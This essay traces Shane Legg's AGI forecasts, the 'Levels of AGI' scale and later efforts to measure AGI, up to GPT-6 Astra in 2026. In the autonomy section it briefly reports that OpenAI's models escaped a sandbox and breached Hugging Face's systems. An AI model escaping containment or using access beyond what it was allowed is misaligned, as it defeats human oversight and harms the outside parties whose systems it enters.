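Todd's most striking example bears on Legg's doubts about creativity, because it shows that the successors to the 2023 models can go beyond what people have already written. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd says AI did so in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

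Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters expected too much on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, where scores stalled near 80% instead of approaching 90%. Todd's scoring also covers benchmarks, revenue and similar measures over a year and a half, and a leader could be roughly right about all of those and still be years off on AGI. Still, Legg's forecast is hard to dismiss as company hype when people with less to gain have made less accurate forecasts.

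### From 50% to 65%

In December 2025 Legg again gave a 50% chance by 2028, this time for what he called "minimal AGI", in a conversation with the mathematician Hannah Fry, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He defined minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human cognition, including tasks such as devising a new scientific theory or composing a symphony, and he expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg* reports that he thought minimal AGI was one to five years away, probably about two. The two-year estimate would put full AGI between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033.

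Minimal AGI is close to what Legg had called "AGI" in 2023, so the new label hardly changes the forecast. But his test became stricter, because teams of people would now search for weaknesses for months, with access to every detail of the system.

The DeepMind Institute, which Legg co-directs, defines AGI differently in its launch essay of September 2026, as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. This is closer to Legg's full AGI. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that in the essay the institute acknowledged failures at some basic tasks but expected developers to close those gaps soon. Legg, who had predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny AGI when it came, told the *Financial Times* that it was premature to say AGI had arrived. He also called Amodei's proposal to slow, but not pause, the release of the strongest models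 "worth considering".

On 25 November 2026 Legg raised his estimate to a 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028. The deadline is also tighter, because "by 2028" could include all of that year. Running the log-normal curve forward, again counting from 2010 and assuming no AGI by each date, shows how much his forecast had changed.

| When he spoke | Old curve: chance by the start of 2028 | Old curve: chance by the end of 2028 | What Legg said |
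|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 40% | 49% | 50% for AGI by 2028 |
| December 2025 | 24% | 35% | 50% for minimal AGI by 2028 |
| November 2026 | 14% | 26% | 65% for minimal AGI before 2028 |

In 2023 his figure was about what the old curve implied. By November 2026 it was more than four times what the curve implied, and the choice of starting date can't explain so large a gap. He must have revised his view substantially because of the AI systems of the previous few years. His new deadline leaves 13 months, but his test takes months to run, so a system finished in late 2027 could not pass it until 2028.

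## November 2023: the Levels of AGI paper and its grade for GPT-4's generation

Legg's forecast is only as clear as the term "AGI", which he helped coin. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), he suggested "artificial general intelligence" in 2001 to a group of researchers who needed a title for a book about machines with general abilities. They did not know that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997, in an article on military technology.

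By 2023 people who agreed about what a model could do could still disagree about whether it was AGI, because they used the term differently. Bubeck's team saw "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, while Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that GPT-4 and its rivals already were AGI. In November, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) tried to sort out the meanings in *Position*, the Levels of AGI paper. All eight authors, including Legg, worked at Google DeepMind.

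Morris and colleagues began with nine existing definitions and found a fault in most of them. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a written conversation, mostly shows how easy people are to fool. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which leaves out abilities without a clear price, such as emotional intelligence. Suleyman had proposed asking an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months, but a system aiming only for profit might pursue it in harmful ways. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig relied on breadth alone, but Morris and colleagues objected that a model that can attempt mathematics or code but often gets it wrong isn't good enough to count.

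### Six principles and a scale

From these cases they drew six principles for a definition of AGI:

1. Judge what a system can do, whatever the mechanism. It need not be conscious or think as people do.
2. Measure both generality (how many kinds of task it can do) and performance (how well it does them).
3. Require cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones.
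4. Judge potential, not deployment. A system that could do a job counts even if the law keeps it out of work.
5. Use realistic tasks that people value, even if they are harder to score than the usual benchmarks.
6. Describe the whole path to AGI instead of a single finishing line.

The resulting scale has six levels of performance, with separate columns for narrow and general systems. The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its writing is measured against that of fluent writers rather than adults in general. The authors later renamed Level 4 "Exceptional".

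| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Online services that pass small tasks to people, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, Watson, PaLI, Jigsaw's toxicity detectors; the best language models on some tasks | Not yet achieved |
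| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, and the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Not yet achieved (artificial superintelligence) |

"Levels of AGI" gives a general system the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. As of September 2023, it rated the best language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. It therefore graded ChatGPT and its rivals Emerging AGI. Its table does not list GPT-4 by name, but the paper put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's view of AGI, which covered GPT-4, at the same level. It called the placements approximate and reported no tests of its own to support them.

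"Emerging AGI" sounds closer to AGI than it is. "Levels of AGI" placed most earlier definitions, including Legg's, closest to Competent AGI, one level higher, and the definition in OpenAI's charter at Virtuoso AGI. Hassabis's Einstein test would presumably belong near the top too. People using different definitions could therefore say in 2023 that AGI had arrived, was five years away or was decades away, while agreeing about what GPT-4 could do. On this scale, Legg's 2028 forecast amounted to even odds that AI would climb one level in about five years.

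### Autonomy and risk

Morris and colleagues also proposed a separate scale for autonomy, because people decide how much freedom to give a system and can use even a very capable model as a simple tool.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | General AI likely to make it possible | Examples of new risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | None needed | None |
| 1: Tool | A person stays in control and automates small steps | None needed; narrow AI is enough | Loss of skills, disruption of industries |
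| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work when asked | Emerging AGI | Too much trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | People and AI work as equals | Competent AGI | Emotional attachment to AI, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | AI leads and people guide it | Expert AGI | Mass loss of jobs, widespread loss of purpose |
| 5: Agent | AI acts on its own | Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

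"Levels of AGI" predicted that concerns about extinction would arise mostly at the Virtuoso and Superhuman levels. Below Expert AGI, it attributed the risks more to what people did with AI, by accident or on purpose. On that view, the models of 2023 needed safeguards against misuse and overtrust more than emergency measures. But this doesn't answer the pause letter, which was about GPT-4's successors.

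Capability and autonomy have also turned out to be less closely linked than the table implies, because companies let models act on their own before reaching Virtuoso AGI. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sandbox (a closed test environment) and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). *Levels of AGI* correctly associated misalignment with fully autonomous systems, but misalignment became a practical problem well before the capability level the paper had paired it with.

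"Levels of AGI" did not set out what anyone should do when a model reaches a given level. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published at about the same time, also used levels but attached containment and deployment measures to each.

### No date and no test

The Levels of AGI paper gives no date for any level and no test of which level a system has reached. Morris and colleagues thought a benchmark needed contributions from many disciplines and organisations, so they described its properties and left others to build it. It should keep growing, because nobody can list every task that a general intelligence might do. They expected the pass mark to be "a very high percentage" of tasks but probably below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. They also warned that progress between levels might not be steady, and that a system able to learn new skills might advance much faster.

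Without a task list and a pass mark, the same system can receive different grades. A hypothetical system might rank at the 95th percentile of skilled adults in mathematics (Expert), the 60th in writing (Competent) and the 20th in learning a new skill (Emerging at best). Its overall grade would depend on how finely the testers divide each subject and on whether "most tasks" means more than half or, say, 90%.

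| Task list | Competent or better | Expert or better | Grade if "most" is over half | Grade if "most" is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, writing and learning count once each | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Competent AGI | Emerging AGI |
| Mathematics counts as five tasks (arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus) | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | Expert AGI | Emerging AGI |
| Learning counts as six tasks (six kinds of learning) | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 | Emerging AGI | Emerging AGI |

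If the testers required learning, the system would be Emerging AGI in every row. "Levels of AGI" left open whether to require learning, although it called metacognitive abilities a prerequisite for generality.

The choice of comparison group matters just as much. Suppose the 60th percentile in writing came from a sample of all adults, 30% of whom could not write the language fluently and scored below everyone who could. Compared with only the fluent writers, the system would have beaten 30 of every 70, or about 43%, and would no longer be rated Competent at writing.

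### Is the scale still useful?

The missing task list remains the most damaging objection. In September 2026, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* still found no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. Morris and colleagues could reply that a shared vocabulary helps even without a test, and they pointed to the levels of driving automation, which made discussion of self-driving cars clearer. The comparison is limited because those levels depend mainly on how much of the driving the car takes over, which is far easier to settle than what counts as most cognitive tasks.

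Comparing AI with skilled adults makes sense because a system that outperforms people who have never learnt to program may still be unable to replace a programmer. But every task then needs its own comparison group, and someone has to decide who counts as skilled.

Some researchers doubt that AGI is a sensible goal, and fear that defining levels of AGI encourages people to pursue them. Two 2024 papers give that fear some support. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* used Google DeepMind's table to plot a route from Emerging to Expert AGI. *How Far Are We From AGI* based another scale on the same six principles, and its top level is a system that improves itself with no human involvement. The best defence of the Google DeepMind scale is that governments need a way to describe these systems whether or not building them is wise. *Levels of AGI* also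 argued that people should often choose less autonomy than the technology allows, or no AI at all, as in exams and some teaching.

### A score out of 100

Two later projects tried to make AGI measurable. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025), which Bengio co-authored, defined AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult.

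The task list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from about a century of test results. It covers ten broad abilities, measured with tests adapted from ones designed for people. Each ability is worth ten points, and a full score of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
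| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 probably deserved slightly more than 27. It got zero for visual processing on the grounds that it could not perceive images, but OpenAI's own report described a model that accepted them. Full marks for perception would add only four points.

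The zeros for storing long-term memories are more important, because Legg had described this gap to Patel in 2023. Over more than two years, the mathematics score rose from four points to ten while the score for storing memories stayed at zero. This can be missed in the total, since a system could reach 90% without being able to remember anything from the day before.

The totals also give weak support for Legg's date. GPT-5 came out about 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more, and at that rate a model would reach 100 in early 2029, close to the date he gave. But this extrapolation uses only two points, and it assumes that memory storage will improve as the other abilities did, when it had not improved at all. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

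### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published its own response to the lack of a test, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), with Morris and Legg again among the authors. The paper divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

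In their procedure, testers first give the AI system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. A large sample of people then does the same tasks under the same conditions, with access to the same tools. Finally, the testers work out what percentage of the sample the system beats in each faculty and draw up a profile.

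The sample should represent adults with at least a secondary education. For specialised subjects, this is a much lower bar than in 2023. Most such adults remember little calculus, so a system could easily beat the median person in the sample and still fall well below the median of people who know calculus. But the framework is stricter in another way, because it tests for weaknesses in all ten faculties, while the 2023 scale covered only "most tasks". The authors thought that a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty would probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. They wanted further scrutiny before drawing conclusions even about a system at the 99th percentile in all ten.

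Burnell and colleagues reported no scores for real models, only three example profiles of hypothetical systems, and they thought existing benchmarks could not provide the missing scores. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, the announcement accompanying the framework, Burnell and Kelly (2026) offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Two and a half years after the Levels of AGI paper, Google DeepMind had a much better plan for a test but still lacked tests for these five abilities, which made up half of the framework's list.

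### Where the models of late 2026 fall

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Neither man gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society pointed out. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do but Astra can't. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* took a position in between.

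Mathematics is the easiest part to grade. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in November with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check each step, and Lean's community certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Results like these put the best systems at Virtuoso level or above in mathematics, but they come from different systems, and the scale applies to one system at a time. AGI Society made the same point about OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, noting that an internal model stronger than Astra produced it.

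There is also good evidence that Astra can learn. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar environments, like video games without instructions, where the player must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested on 96% of levels. It scored 99.9% when the software around it preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, but 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it had chosen to keep. Huxiu adds that Astra invented useful shorthand for these environments but could not build on it in later tasks. So learning within a task has improved greatly since GPT-4, but lasting memory still seems weak.

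Astra's performance on ordinary work gives the most reason for doubt. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, two benchmarks for AI agents. According to Huxiu, it could work alone for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. The same article describes a San Francisco shop run by an AI manager that fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without much thought and lost $62,000 in four months. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model a genuine advance but expected many problems with open-ended, real-world tasks.

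None of these benchmark scores is a percentile. An agent that completes 41% of a set of tasks might beat the median skilled adult if the tasks are hard enough, and only the ARC-AGI-3 score here comes with a direct human comparison. If "most tasks" means a bare majority, the best models of late 2026 could reasonably be called Competent AGI. If it means the "very high percentage" that Morris and colleagues had in mind, those models are probably still Emerging AGI, the grade ChatGPT received in 2023.
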